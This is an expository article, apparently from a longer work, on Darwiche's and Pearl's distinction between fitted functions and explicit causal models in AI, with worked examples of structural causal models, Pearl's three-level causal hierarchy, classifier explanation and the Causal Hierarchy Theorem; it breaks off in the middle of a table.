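# Model-free and model-based representations in AI: Pearl's and Darwiche's distinction and what it means for learning

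## Fitted functions, explicit models and three levels of causal question

An AI system can store what it knows in two broad forms. One is a function fitted to examples, which turns an input into an output, as when a program turns the pixels of a photograph into the label "dog". Researchers call this a "function-based" or "model-free" representation. The other is an explicit model, which they call a "model-based" representation. It describes the parts of some piece of the world and how they affect one another. People can use such a model to answer many different questions, including some that nobody had in mind when building it.

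Both approaches date from the early decades of AI, but the contrast between them became a subject of dispute in the late 2010s. By then, neural networks, which are functions with very many adjustable parameters, had overtaken systems built on explicit knowledge at tasks such as recognising images and speech. Adnan Darwiche, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, described this success in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) as fitting functions to data without modelling the environment. His colleague Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), connected the point to a mathematical theory of cause and effect and concluded that such learning cannot by itself lead to human-level AI. Judging that conclusion requires distinguishing between the data a system learns from, the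 way its builders train it, and what it ends up representing.

### The balloon and the map

Darwiche uses a small machine to explain why a function is not yet a model. Someone blows air into a balloon, and the balloon pushes up a lever that rests on top of it. If X is the amount of air and Y is the height of the lever, one can take enough measurements to fit a curve, Y = f(X), that predicts the height of the lever for a new puff of air. For some purposes that is enough. But the curve contains no information about rubber or pressure, or even that there is a balloon. One can't use it to work out what happens if somebody pinches the balloon, or to explain why the lever does not rise in proportion to the air. A description of the mechanism would make both possible.

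One could add pinching as an input and collect new measurements with the balloon pinched. One would then have to do the same for a leak, a heavier lever and every combination of these changes, and the function would grow each time.

Darwiche illustrates the same point with a navigation example from Pearl. One traveller has a map, and another has a device that gives only a list of left and right turns. Both arrive if the route is open. If a roadblock closes it, the list is useless, but the traveller with the map can work out another way. A device that stored a separate list for every possible set of closures would need unlimited storage. Still, a list is quick to follow and works well while the destination and the roads stay the same. Darwiche credits the AI researcher Hector Geffner with a similar remark, that functions are perhaps better suited to cases where the goals are fixed.

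### Structural causal models

Pearl's formal version of an explicit model is the structural causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines it by four components: the variables the model explains; background variables, whose values come from outside the model; a function for each explained variable, which produces its value from other variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables.

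An invented example with two equations shows how this works. Let U be the severity of a person's headache in the morning, either 2 or 6 on a ten-point scale, with half the population at each value. Let X be 1 if the person takes a tablet and 0 if not, and let Y be the pain an hour later.

X := 1 if U = 6, and 0 if U = 2

Y := U − 2X

People with bad headaches take the tablet, people with mild ones do not, and the tablet reduces pain by two points. The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left, so the equations cannot be rearranged as in ordinary algebra. The system's causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Here, arrows run from X to Y and from U to both. U is a confounder because it affects both the supposed cause, X, and the supposed effect, Y.

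Suppose a researcher has records of X and Y but not of U. Everyone who took the tablet ends with pain at 4, and everyone who did not ends with pain at 2. A function fitted to these records predicts pain without error, but anyone who used it to decide whether to take the tablet would decide against it.

To find what the tablet does, we have to change the system. Pearl writes do(x) for setting a variable to the value x from outside, rather than observing that it has that value. In the model, this means replacing the equation for X with a constant and leaving the equation for Y and the distribution of U unchanged. Under do(X = 1), everybody takes the tablet, so half the population ends with a pain level of 0 and half with 4, an average of 2. Under do(X = 0), nobody takes it, and the average is 4. The tablet therefore halves average pain, even though the people who take it are in more pain than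 those who don't.

Such reversals also occur in less tidy cases. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which doctors tend to prescribe a drug for a symptom that occurs only in patients with a natural resistance to the disease. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if all patients were given the drug, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody received it, so the drug lowers survival on average.

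A counterfactual asks what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. For example, Ann took a tablet and has a pain of 4 an hour later, and we want to know what her pain would have been without the tablet. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the answer with a three-step procedure. Abduction adjusts the background variables to fit what happened. Ann took the tablet, so U was 6. Action performs the intervention, here do(X = 0). Prediction computes the outcome in the altered model with the adjusted background variables, which gives a pain of 6. This differs from the average of 4 under do(X = 0) because the question is about Ann, not the population.

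According to the same textbook, counterfactual answers depend strongly on how the background variables enter the equations. Two models can predict the same effect for every intervention and still give different counterfactual answers about Ann. For example, if half of treated patients and half of untreated patients recover, the treatment may do nothing, or it may cure the half who would not have recovered without it and prevent the other half from recovering. A randomised trial would produce the same figures in both cases, but only in the first would a treated patient who recovered have done so without the treatment.

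### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels by what one must know to answer them. *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie's account of the theory for general readers, illustrates all three with a shop that sells toothpaste and dental floss.

Association concerns what one can expect after observing something, such as how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to buy floss too. A shop can calculate this from its sales records as the share of toothpaste buyers who also bought floss. This is written P(y | x), the probability of y given that one has observed x.

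Questions about intervention concern the effect of an action, such as what will happen to floss sales if a shop doubles the price of toothpaste. The probability of a given result is written P(y | do(x)), where x is the new toothpaste price and y is the level of floss sales. Records from an earlier period of high prices may mislead, because a shortage, for example, may have raised the price in every other shop too. If only one shop doubles its price, customers can buy toothpaste elsewhere.

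Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened in a past case if something had been different, such as whether a customer who bought toothpaste would still have bought it at twice the price. Pearl writes such a question as P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. No experiment can settle it directly, because nobody can offer the same customer both prices at the same moment.

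*A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that the three-step procedure gives answers about association if the action step is left out, and about intervention if abduction is left out. With both steps, it also gives answers about counterfactuals. A complete structural causal model is therefore enough to answer questions at all three levels. Pearl holds that one cannot use data at one level to answer questions at a higher level without further assumptions, and Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a precise form of this.

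### What "model-free" means to whom

In a footnote, Pearl lists "model-free", "model-blind", "black-box" and "data-centric" as names for inference at the level of association, and adds Darwiche's "function-fitting". These terms overlap but are not the same. Reinforcement learning researchers use "model-free" in yet another sense, so the word now has three meanings that a reader can easily confuse.

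For Pearl, a system is model-free if it has no causal account of where its data came from. It stays at the level of association if it optimises some property of the observed data without reference to anything outside them, whatever its internal structure or training goal.

Darwiche is concerned with how a system arrives at its answers. A function computes its output directly, and a computer can evaluate it quickly. A model may require long reasoning to produce an answer, but it is more versatile. Darwiche credits Dan Roth, another AI researcher, with observing that a learned function usually gives only the values of its output variables, whereas a system can answer further queries by reasoning from a learned model of how the variables behave together.

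In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns from reward which actions to take. Methods are called model-based or model-free depending on whether the agent learns a predictor of its environment. According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), model-based methods first estimate from data how the environment moves from state to state and what rewards it gives, then use that model to plan. Model-free methods don't build such a model. Q-learning, the standard example, keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each state and corrects it after every step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes model-free learning as finding the best action for every state directly from interaction.

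Even within this field, the distinction is blurred. Many model-free agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that one can regard this store as a model of the environment, made of remembered cases instead of equations. The survey adds that agents often train inside a simulator, which is a complete model of their world, and that many widely used methods never plan with it. Agents that use these methods count as model-free even though they train inside a model.

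The table applies the three tests to four kinds of system, going by how their builders designed them.

| System | Causal account of the data's source? | Answers by reasoning? | Learned predictor of the environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | No | No | Does not apply: it takes no actions |
| Bayesian network learned from data | No, unless its arrows stand for causes | Yes | Does not apply: it takes no actions |
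| Game player trained by Q-learning | None written down, but it learns from its own actions | No | No |
| Language model trained to predict text | No | No, for each single prediction | Does not apply at this stage |

Pearl's and Darwiche's distinctions agree about the image classifier but differ about the Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. A program can use it to compute how likely some facts are given others. This is reasoning on an explicit structure, so the network is a model by Darwiche's test. Pearl, who invented Bayesian networks, lists them alongside neural networks as tools for the level of association, so an explicit model need not be a causal one. Pearl and Mackenzie relate that the networks could not handle interventions until 1991, when researchers added the rule of cutting the arrows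 into a variable that somebody sets by hand, and that counterfactuals followed in 1994.

The game player fits Pearl's scheme less well. It gets its data by making moves and seeing what follows, not from passive records, so Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention and most other machine learning at the level of association. An agent can therefore be model-free in the reinforcement learning sense and still learn from interventions. But Q-learning does not provide a description that can be used to work out the effect of a changed rule.

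Game-playing programs that search ahead are even harder to classify. Pearl and Mackenzie treat AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an instance of learning by association. Darwiche denies that AlphaGo is simply a neural network and calls it a great example of combining functions with models, because it uses trained networks to guide a search through possible moves. Darwiche's description is better, because the search relies on the rules of the game, which specify exactly how each move changes the board and so provide knowledge about the results of actions.

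A language model is by design a fitted function, trained to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually go on to train it with reward, mostly by methods that are model-free in the reinforcement-learning sense. It may write out many intermediate steps before it answers, so a long answer can take thousands of evaluations of the function, each building on the last. The "no" in the table therefore applies to a single evaluation and may not apply to the whole chain. The table also leaves open whether the trained network contains a model. Nobody wrote one into it, but training may have produced an implicit one, which researchers would have to recover from the network's behaviour or internal activity.

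### Learning and reasoning as a separate division

*A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Harmelen and ten Teije, 2019) treats the division between learning and reasoning as separate from the division between functions and models. The first concerns the task. Learning, or induction, goes from particular observations to general statements, while reasoning, or deduction, goes from general statements to particular conclusions. The second concerns the representation, and for this the paper adopts Pearl and Darwiche's terms.

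Some systems learn from data but use an explicit model throughout. Van Harmelen and ten Teije mention Markov Logic Networks, which learn how much weight to give each relation in a graphical model, and Inductive Logic Programming, which learns rules in a logical language designed for deduction. People have also written functions by hand. Darwiche includes the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules engineers drew up by interviewing specialists, for example in medical diagnosis. So we cannot tell whether a system has a model from the fact that it learned from data, although, as van Harmelen and ten Teije grant, the great majority of modern machine learning uses function-based representations.

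What makes a representation model-based is less clear than the confident use of the term suggests. van Harmelen and ten Teije find no consensus in the literature and offer a list of properties that authors typically ascribe to such representations:

- compositional: the meaning of the whole follows from the meaning of its parts;
- referential: its symbols stand for objects and relations in the world;
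- homologous: its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents;
- interpretable: people can understand and trace it;
- symbolic, as opposed to numeric;
- discrete, as opposed to continuous.

The list suits logic and databases of facts better than it suits Pearl's own models. The headache example is numeric, and a physicist's model of the balloon would be continuous as well, yet both are explicit models in the full sense. Pearl's argument depends on being able to change one mechanism while leaving the others alone, which Pearl and Mackenzie call modularity. In their illustration, early humans planning a mammoth hunt can change the number of hunters in their mental picture from eight to nine without thinking through the weather again. This requires parts that correspond to parts of the world, but the parts need not be words or symbols, or be readable by anyone. A neural network could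 in principle meet the requirement using only numbers.

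## What Darwiche and Pearl argued from 2017 to 2021

Darwiche and Pearl doubted that fitting functions to data would lead to human-level AI, but for different reasons. Darwiche asked which abilities have functions small enough to store and easy enough to learn, and left the answer open. Pearl argued from the kind of information that data contain, and reached a firm conclusion.

### Darwiche's argument

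In the 2017 paper, Darwiche points out that any behaviour, intelligent or not, can be described as a function from what a system senses to what it thinks or does. So being a function does not by itself limit what a neural network can do. Any limits come from how large a function the task requires and how hard that function is to estimate from examples.

1. Some tasks that people associate with thought, such as recognising objects in certain kinds of image, turned out to have functions simple enough to fit with the data, computers and statistical methods of the 2010s.
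2. Developers and users of these applications also accepted a lower standard of success than early AI researchers had set.
3. Success at these tasks, by this standard, does not show that other cognitive tasks have equally simple functions, or that approximations will do where errors matter more.

Darwiche concluded that nobody yet knew how far function-fitting could go, and that the field needed a theory of which cognitive tasks can be performed by functions that are small, learnable and easy to approximate.

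Translation is Darwiche's main example of the lower standard. Early researchers measured how far a system fell short of perfection, for instance by translating a sentence from English into Russian and back. By 2017 people mostly used machine translation to read web pages, and a reader who knows no French is glad to get even the gist. Darwiche describes this as measuring the distance from 0% instead of from 100%. Similarly, a telephone system that fails to understand a caller can pass the call to a human operator, and an image search for cats does little harm if it returns a dog. Later systems have met several of the tests that Darwiche had in mind, so his premise about lower standards describes 2017 rather than the present. Which remaining tasks have simple functions does not depend on that premise.

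The paper's title refers to another reason for caution. Eagles see better and cats navigate better than any machine of the period, and parrots can imitate speech, yet nobody credits these animals with human intelligence. Darwiche also recalls the 1980s, when enthusiasts claimed that expert systems surpassed human specialists in some fields. Interest collapsed once researchers could see which applications suited these systems.

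The theory Darwiche asks for has a precedent in work on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. Computer scientists have catalogued how much space each kind of Boolean function takes up in various formats. Darwiche wants a similar catalogue for functions such as the one from sounds to words, and results on whether training can find them. At a workshop in 2017, one speaker presented very simple functions that the training methods of the day failed to learn. Some participants dismissed the result, saying the functions had no practical importance, but they had no firm basis for this claim without a theory of which functions matter for cognition.

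### Does a function need an entry for every case?

The same paper reports a stronger argument by Pearl that would settle part of this open question. Using the example of the traveller with the list of turns, Darwiche writes that a function cannot encode instructions for every combination of closed roads because its size is bounded.

With 30 roads, each either open or blocked, there are 2^30 combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A function does not need a separate entry for each one, just as a pocket calculator does not store the sum of every pair of numbers.

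Suppose the 30 roads are two-way and join 20 junctions. Let d(v) be an estimate of the distance from junction v to the destination. It starts at 0 for the destination and at some very large number everywhere else. For every pair of neighbouring junctions u and v, we then replace d(v) by

min( d(v), d(u) + length(u, v) + M·b(u, v) )

Here b(u, v) is 1 if the road between them is blocked and 0 if it is open, and M is a number large enough to rule out blocked roads. One round covers 30 roads in both directions, so it takes 60 updates. Nineteen rounds are always enough, because a shortest route visits each of the 20 junctions at most once. After 1,140 updates, the traveller at any junction can head for the neighbour that gives the smallest total.

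This is the Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. Because the number of steps never changes, an engineer could wire it as a fixed circuit that takes the 30 blockages as inputs. A neural network could also carry it out, since min(a, b) equals a − max(0, a − b), and many artificial neurons compute max(0, x). A small function can therefore handle all 1.07 billion cases, so the number of cases does not show how large the function must be.

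To repair the argument, one would have to show that no small circuit can answer the question. Such questions probably exist. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (Darwiche, 2020) lists several candidates that involve Bayesian networks. One is to find the most probable combination of values for all the variables. The yes-or-no form of this problem is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that circuits for such problems must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the input, though not necessarily exponentially. If they are right, no family of small circuits can answer this question for all Bayesian networks.

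But the difficulty then also affects a program that reasons with a model, because its running time can grow just as badly. The model gives a short description and lets the program spend longer on a hard case, whereas a fixed function does the same amount of work for every input. No one has shown that ordinary human thinking requires exact answers to the hardest cases.

Knowledge compilation, Darwiche's own field, shows how a small representation can cover a huge number of cases. Its methods turn a logical description into a circuit that can answer certain questions in time proportional to the circuit's size. A map of San Francisco in the 2020 paper has 10,500 road segments. The number of ways to select some of them has more than 3,000 digits, and most selections do not form a route. Researchers compiled the map into a circuit with about 8.9 million connections that separates valid routes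 from invalid ones, and used GPS records to learn how probable each route is.

They did this by dividing the city into regions and assuming that a driver's path within a region depends on the rest of the journey only through the points of entry and exit. Without such structure, compilation can fail. According to Darwiche, the size of one common type of circuit can range from linear to exponential, depending on how the variables are arranged.

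The 30-road circuit is small for the same reason. It has a group of components for each road, so its wiring follows the map. A compact function for a structured problem may therefore contain something very like a model. Darwiche's call for a theory of learnability still applies to the separate question of whether training would find such a function.

### Learners, solvers and the two systems of the mind

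Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, describes this trade between preparation and thinking time by comparing "learners" with "solvers". Both turn inputs into outputs. A learner learns its function in advance from data or experience. A solver receives a description of a problem, such as the possible actions and the goal, and works out the answer when asked.

Geffner's clearest comparison uses Atari video games. DQN, a neural network, learns to play them by model-free reinforcement learning. IW(1), a planning program, tries out sequences of moves in a simulator before each move. It keeps a new situation only if some feature of the game, such as a particular value in memory, appears for the first time in that search. The number of situations it examines therefore grows in proportion to the number of features, not exponentially. The two programs play about equally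 well. DQN needs a great deal of training but then responds at once, while IW(1) needs no training but takes about half a second per move.

A solver can even handle some classification problems that seem suited to a fitted function. Suppose someone on a grid has moved up twice from the centre, and we want to know which of several targets they are heading for. For each target, a planner computes the length of the shortest route that includes the two moves and the length of the shortest route that does not. If the route with the moves is shorter, the moves count as evidence for that target, and Bayes' rule turns this evidence into a probability for each target. The method takes two runs of the planner per target and no training examples.

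Geffner draws a parallel between such contrasts and a psychological theory that Daniel Kahneman popularised as fast and slow thinking. System 1 is fast, automatic and specialised, like a learner, and System 2 is slow, deliberate and general, like a solver. People need both, because reasoning takes so much effort that System 2 depends on quick suggestions from System 1, while accumulated experience fails when a problem is new. Planners similarly need guidance. Many of them estimate how far they are from a goal by first solving a simplified version of the problem in which no action undoes the result of another.

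Geffner concludes that learners alone cannot provide the flexible, transparent reasoning of System 2, and proposes combining them with solvers, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. The parallel is suggestive, but it does not show that slow thinking needs a separate component, since a system might also think slowly by running a learned function many times. Solvers are general, but somebody has to give them a description, or model, of the problem. Geffner acknowledges this and lists learning such models from raw observations as an unsolved problem.

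Geffner's objection about input size has held up less well. Geffner argues that neural networks take inputs of a fixed size, so they can learn Go, which has a fixed board, but not a general method for stacking any number of blocks. Geffner mentions attention mechanisms, which let a network select the relevant parts of a long input, as a proposed remedy but doubts that they are enough. Language models, which rely on attention, now accept texts of very different lengths, up to a limit.

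### Can a function answer "why?"

Darwiche's other strong claim in 2017 is that models can explain why a system made a decision, "but functions cannot". A patient will want to know why a program recommended surgery, and people will want an explanation when a self-driving car kills someone or a face recognition system leads to a wrongful arrest.

Within a year, Darwiche was helping to develop methods that explain the outputs of trained classifiers. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) converts a classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that checks one feature after another and ends in yes or no. A small example from Darwiche's 2020 paper shows why this is possible. A classifier takes the results of a blood test, a urine test and a scan, computes the probability that a patient is pregnant, and reports a pregnancy if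 the probability exceeds a threshold. There are only eight possible combinations of results, and each leads to either yes or no, so a logical formula can always give the same output without using probabilities.

With many features, there are too many combinations to check one at a time, so the conversion program fixes one feature after another and looks for partial cases that match. Two partial cases match if they lead to the same output as each other for every setting of the remaining features, and the program then has to process only one of them. Such matches are common because the exact probabilities often make no difference to the output. In an example from Darwiche's *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), the probability that the classifier assigns to "yes" before seeing any features could be anything from 0.684 to 0.970 without changing any decision.

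One can use the formula to compute the reasons for an output. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. Suppose a patient, Susan, has a positive scan, blood test and urine test. The positive scan is one sufficient reason, and the positive blood and urine tests together are another. The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or".

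Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, apply these definitions to an invented classifier for college admissions. It admits three groups:

- first-time applicants who passed the entrance exam and have either good grades or work experience;
- repeat applicants who passed the exam and come from a rich town;
- anyone with good grades, work experience and a home in a rich town.

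Scott, a repeat applicant with every advantage, is admitted. All four sufficient reasons for this decision include his coming from a rich town, so the decision is biased, and he would have been rejected otherwise. Robin has the same record but is applying for the first time. Two of the five sufficient reasons for admitting Robin do not include the town, so this decision is unbiased. The other three do, which proves that the classifier will make a biased decision about some other applicant. The method can also answer counterfactual questions. For example, it shows that April, a first-time applicant from a poorer town, would be admitted even without work experience, because she passed the exam and has good grades.

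The number of sufficient reasons can grow exponentially with the number of features, but Darwiche and Hirth can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the circuit. Wherever the circuit branches on a feature, they add a path for cases where both branches give a positive output. They then delete every condition that the applicant does not meet.

The approach also works for some neural networks. Darwiche describes a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones in 16 by 16 pixel images with 98.74% accuracy. For one image of a zero, three of the 256 pixels were a sufficient reason. As long as those three stay white, the network classifies the image as a zero, regardless of the other 253. Two networks that distinguish ones from twos had similar accuracies, 98.18% and 96.93%. But averaged over all 2^256 possible images, reversing the first network's answer took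 11.77 changed pixels, while reversing the second's took only 3.62. The circuit for the second network has just 440 connections.

So the 2017 claim was too broad. We can often find out why a function gave a particular output if we first turn the function into something we can reason about. But we then learn about the function, not about the world. In the headache example, the complete reason why the fitted function predicts a pain of 4 for someone is that they took the tablet. This correctly describes the function, but the tablet actually reduced the pain. A patient who asks why a program recommends surgery probably wants to know what surgery would do, and the program's reasons may not help with that. Darwiche distinguished in 2020 between reasoning about "what was learned" and reasoning about the real world.

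Scale also limits the conversion. The digit networks took black-or-white pixels as inputs and had two possible answers. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) argues that converting a whole classifier is less likely to work at large sizes than computing a few explanations directly. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) extends the conversion to Bayesian network classifiers with more than two possible answers.

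### Pearl's argument

Pearl's objection applies to a function of any size, whether or not anyone can explain it. The argument in his 2018 paper has three premises.

1. To answer a question about intervention or a counterfactual, a system needs information from that level or a higher one.
2. A learner that optimises some property of observed data, without reference to the world outside the data, has information only at the level of association.
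3. Human intelligence depends on answering questions about interventions and counterfactuals, including ones about actions that nobody has tried.

Conclusion: human-level AI "cannot emerge solely from model-blind learning machines", and requires a combination of data and models.

Bareinboim and colleagues later proved a precise version of the first premise. Pearl appeals to prehistory to support the third. Eagles and snakes took millions of years to evolve excellent eyes, but humans built eyeglasses and telescopes within about a thousand years. Pearl attributes the difference to a mental model of the environment that humans can alter in imagination. This explanation is a conjecture about evolution, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that people often ask such questions and can answer many of them.

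The second premise is the doubtful one. Pearl defends it against researchers who object that deep learning is more than curve-fitting because it aims to do well on new data, not just to match the old. He replies that the choice of objective makes no difference. This is right for passively collected data, but a learner can get beyond association by optimising a property of its data if the data come from interventions. Suppose that a coin toss, and not the severity of the headache, had decided who took the tablet. The records would then show an average pain of 2 among those who took it and 4 among the others, and the same curve-fitting method would lead to the right advice because the records come from an intervention. Pearl accepts that randomised trials provide information about interventions, and that children get it by playing with objects.

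The term "model-blind" is also ambiguous. If it means that a system contains no causal model even after training, the conclusion follows, but we have to examine a trained network to find out whether it applies. If it means only that nobody built a model in at the start, the argument also needs the premise that training cannot produce one, which Pearl does not defend. In the 2018 paper, he observes that most learning machines of the time did not provide a representation from which one could derive the answers, but this does not prove that no learning machine could.

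In 2018, Pearl argued that the three levels explain why "statistics-based" systems cannot reason about actions. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) limits this claim to systems "based only on associations" and to novel actions, and calls an understanding of cause and effect necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. Pearl revised the position again after the release of ChatGPT.

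### The seven tools and the Greek astronomers

To show what causal models add, Pearl lists seven tasks that, on this account, lie beyond systems that learn only associations:

1. stating causal assumptions in a diagram, so that people can judge them and test some of them against data;
2. predicting the effect of an action despite confounders, where the assumptions allow it;
3. answering counterfactual questions about individuals;
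4. separating the direct effect of a cause from the part that passes through intermediate variables;
5. adapting conclusions to new conditions, and correcting for unrepresentative samples;
6. recovering relationships when data are missing for reasons connected with the missing values;
7. finding out which causal models are compatible with the data.

The list makes a good case that causal models are useful. It leaves open how a machine might come to have one, though the last item suggests one way. Pearl writes that, under mild assumptions, a systematic search can sometimes narrow down the possible models enough to answer causal questions from the data alone.

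The 2018 paper ends with a comparison of Babylonian and Greek astronomy, taken from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The Babylonians predicted events in the sky more accurately than the Greeks but had no theory of what produced them. The Greeks imagined tubes filled with fire, whose small holes appeared as stars, and an Earth that rode on the backs of turtles. These models were wrong, but according to Pearl, the habit of building them led Eratosthenes to measure the radius of the Earth in the third century BC, an idea that "would never have occurred to a Babylonian curve-fitter".

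In the traditional account, Eratosthenes compared the angle of the midday sun at two places in Egypt and found a difference of about a fiftieth of a circle, so the Earth's circumference had to be about fifty times the distance between them. This inference requires a model of a round Earth and a distant sun, which no table of past sightings contains, however accurate the table is. The story illustrates how a model can suggest a new measurement. It is weaker as evidence about machines, because it doesn't show whether a learner with enough varied data would form such a model on its own.

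### The case against radical empiricism

Pearl came closer to addressing that question in a July 2020 blog post, which became the short paper *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2021). He was responding to a lecturer who had told an audience that all knowledge comes from observed data, whether through the senses or through culture and genes. Pearl writes that, taken to an extreme, this view suggests one could start with a simple network resembling an amoeba, let it interact with its environment, mutate and reproduce, and eventually get an Einstein. The paper gives three reasons not to rely on this approach.

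The first, expediency, is that evolution is too slow. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, data were sparse and unreliable, and people had to act quickly using existing models of how epidemics spread. Scientific knowledge also helps people decide which data are worth collecting.

In discussing transparency, Pearl argues that a machine must represent its knowledge in some form, wherever the knowledge comes from, and that the form determines which questions the machine can answer. He concludes that researchers should study what different representations make possible. This is the earlier argument about levels, now applied to the representation a system ends up with instead of how the system learned.

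The third reason is explainability. People think about policy, blame and personal decisions in terms of cause and effect, so a machine must explain its conclusions to them in those terms. This requirement applies to the machine's output and does not determine what the machine must contain.

These arguments do not prove that learning from data must fail. Pearl even allows that radical empiricism may be a valid account of evolution, though he calls it a bad strategy for research. This is consistent with the 2018 argument, because an organism that interacts with its environment is not a passive observer. But it means the dispute is about how much time and resources learning takes, which more data and faster computers can change, even though they could not remove a logical obstacle.

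Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, replied in August 2020, and Pearl's blog post (2020) includes their exchange. Bengio agreed that combining data with human models makes sense when scientists know a lot about their subject. But children under three and chimpanzees have little formal knowledge, Bengio argued, yet both develop an intuitive grasp of cause and effect. He also wanted to build robots that learn without human theories, and AI that discovers theories beyond those of humans. Such learners could observe how things change when they or others act, and Bengio wrote that these observations "are still data, just of a richer kind".

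Bengio gave three answers to the charge that it is silly to ignore existing knowledge. What people think they know is sometimes wrong or incomplete. Researchers also want to understand how intelligence works before language. And working on the harder problem of learning without existing knowledge may lead them sooner to the principles of learning they need.

Pearl replied that a baby and a chimpanzee who receive the same stimuli will not reach the same understanding, because the baby is born with a richer "template" for organising them. Causal modelling can describe such a template precisely, without depending on any particular subject. Pearl added that researchers who have never seen such a template are looking for a needle in a haystack without knowing what a needle looks like. Bengio agreed and classed the template as an inductive bias, the machine learning term for a built-in preference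 that leads a learner to favour some explanations of its data over others.

In the 2021 paper, Pearl says he and Bengio still disagreed about whether machine learning or causal inference should guide the other. Bengio's side treats causal reasoning as a special kind of inductive bias within machine learning, while Pearl regards machine learning as a supplement to causal inference. They disagreed less about the facts. In the exchange, Pearl allows that a researcher might get the template from an expert or discover it from features of the data that stay the same as conditions change. Neither said how much of the template a machine would need from the start.

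## The theorem that observation alone does not settle what an action would do

Researchers already accepted Pearl's first premise, that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. They often put it in the words of the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, "no causes in, no causes out". In 2020, Bareinboim and colleagues stated the premise precisely as the Causal Hierarchy Theorem and proved it. They showed that, for almost every causal system, even perfect knowledge of the answers at one level leaves some question at the next level unanswered.

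"Perfect knowledge" here means knowing the exact probabilities, as if from unlimited data, so the theorem still applies however many records of the same kind we collect.

### Agreement and collapse

The theorem compares models by the probabilities they imply. These include P(Y = 1) at the first level and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) at the second. The counterfactual level adds joint probabilities for the same case under different actions, such as the probability that a patient would recover with a treatment but not without it.

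Two models agree at a level if they give the same number for every probability at that level. The level of intervention collapses into the level of association if every model that agrees with the true model about associations also agrees with it about interventions. A researcher could then use any model that reproduces the observed data to calculate the effect of any action, even if the model's equations were wrong. Likewise, the counterfactual level collapses into the level of intervention if every model that agrees with the true model about interventions also agrees with it about counterfactuals.

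A single rival model rules out a collapse if it matches the true model at the lower level but differs from it on at least one question at the higher level.

It was not obvious that the levels would turn out to be distinct, since apparent differences are not always real. Mathematicians have proved, for example, that the set of fractions is the same size as the set of whole numbers, even though there seem to be more fractions. Similarly, nesting counterfactuals inside each other does not create a fourth level above Pearl's third. A nested counterfactual might ask how well Ann would have slept if she had taken no tablet but her pain had been what it would have been with one. Bareinboim and colleagues show that one can always rewrite such questions as ordinary counterfactual ones.

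### Three models of one treatment

An example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows both gaps. X is 1 if a patient takes a treatment, and Y is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if the patient dies. Two background variables, U₁ and U₂, are independent fair coin tosses, so there are four equally common kinds of patient.

In the no-effect model, one coin decides who takes the treatment and the other decides who recovers:

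X := U₁

Y := U₂

In the hidden-benefit model, patients take the treatment when the two coins match. They recover if U₁ = 1, and the treatment also saves patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1:

X := 1 if U₁ = U₂, and 0 otherwise

Y := 1 if U₁ = 1, or if X = 1, U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1; and 0 otherwise

| U₁, U₂ | No effect: X | No effect: Y | No effect: Y under do(X = 1) | Hidden benefit: X | Hidden benefit: Y | Hidden benefit: Y under do(X = 1) |
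|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both models, each combination of X and Y occurs in exactly one row and so has probability 1/4. Half of the treated patients recover, as do half of the untreated. But if everyone takes the treatment, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2 in the no-effect model and 3/4 in the hidden-benefit model. The treatment would save only the patients with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, who never take it by choice, so the benefit does not appear in the records.

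A randomised trial would distinguish these two models. But, as an earlier example showed, a trial in which half of each group recovers also fits a treatment that saves half of all patients and kills the other half. A help-and-harm model writes out that case:

X := U₁

Y := U₂ if X = 1, and 1 − U₂ if X = 0

| U₁, U₂ | X in both models | No effect: Y | No effect: Y under do(X = 0) | No effect: Y under do(X = 1) | Help and harm: Y | Help and harm: Y under do(X = 0) | Help and harm: Y under do(X = 1) |
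|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
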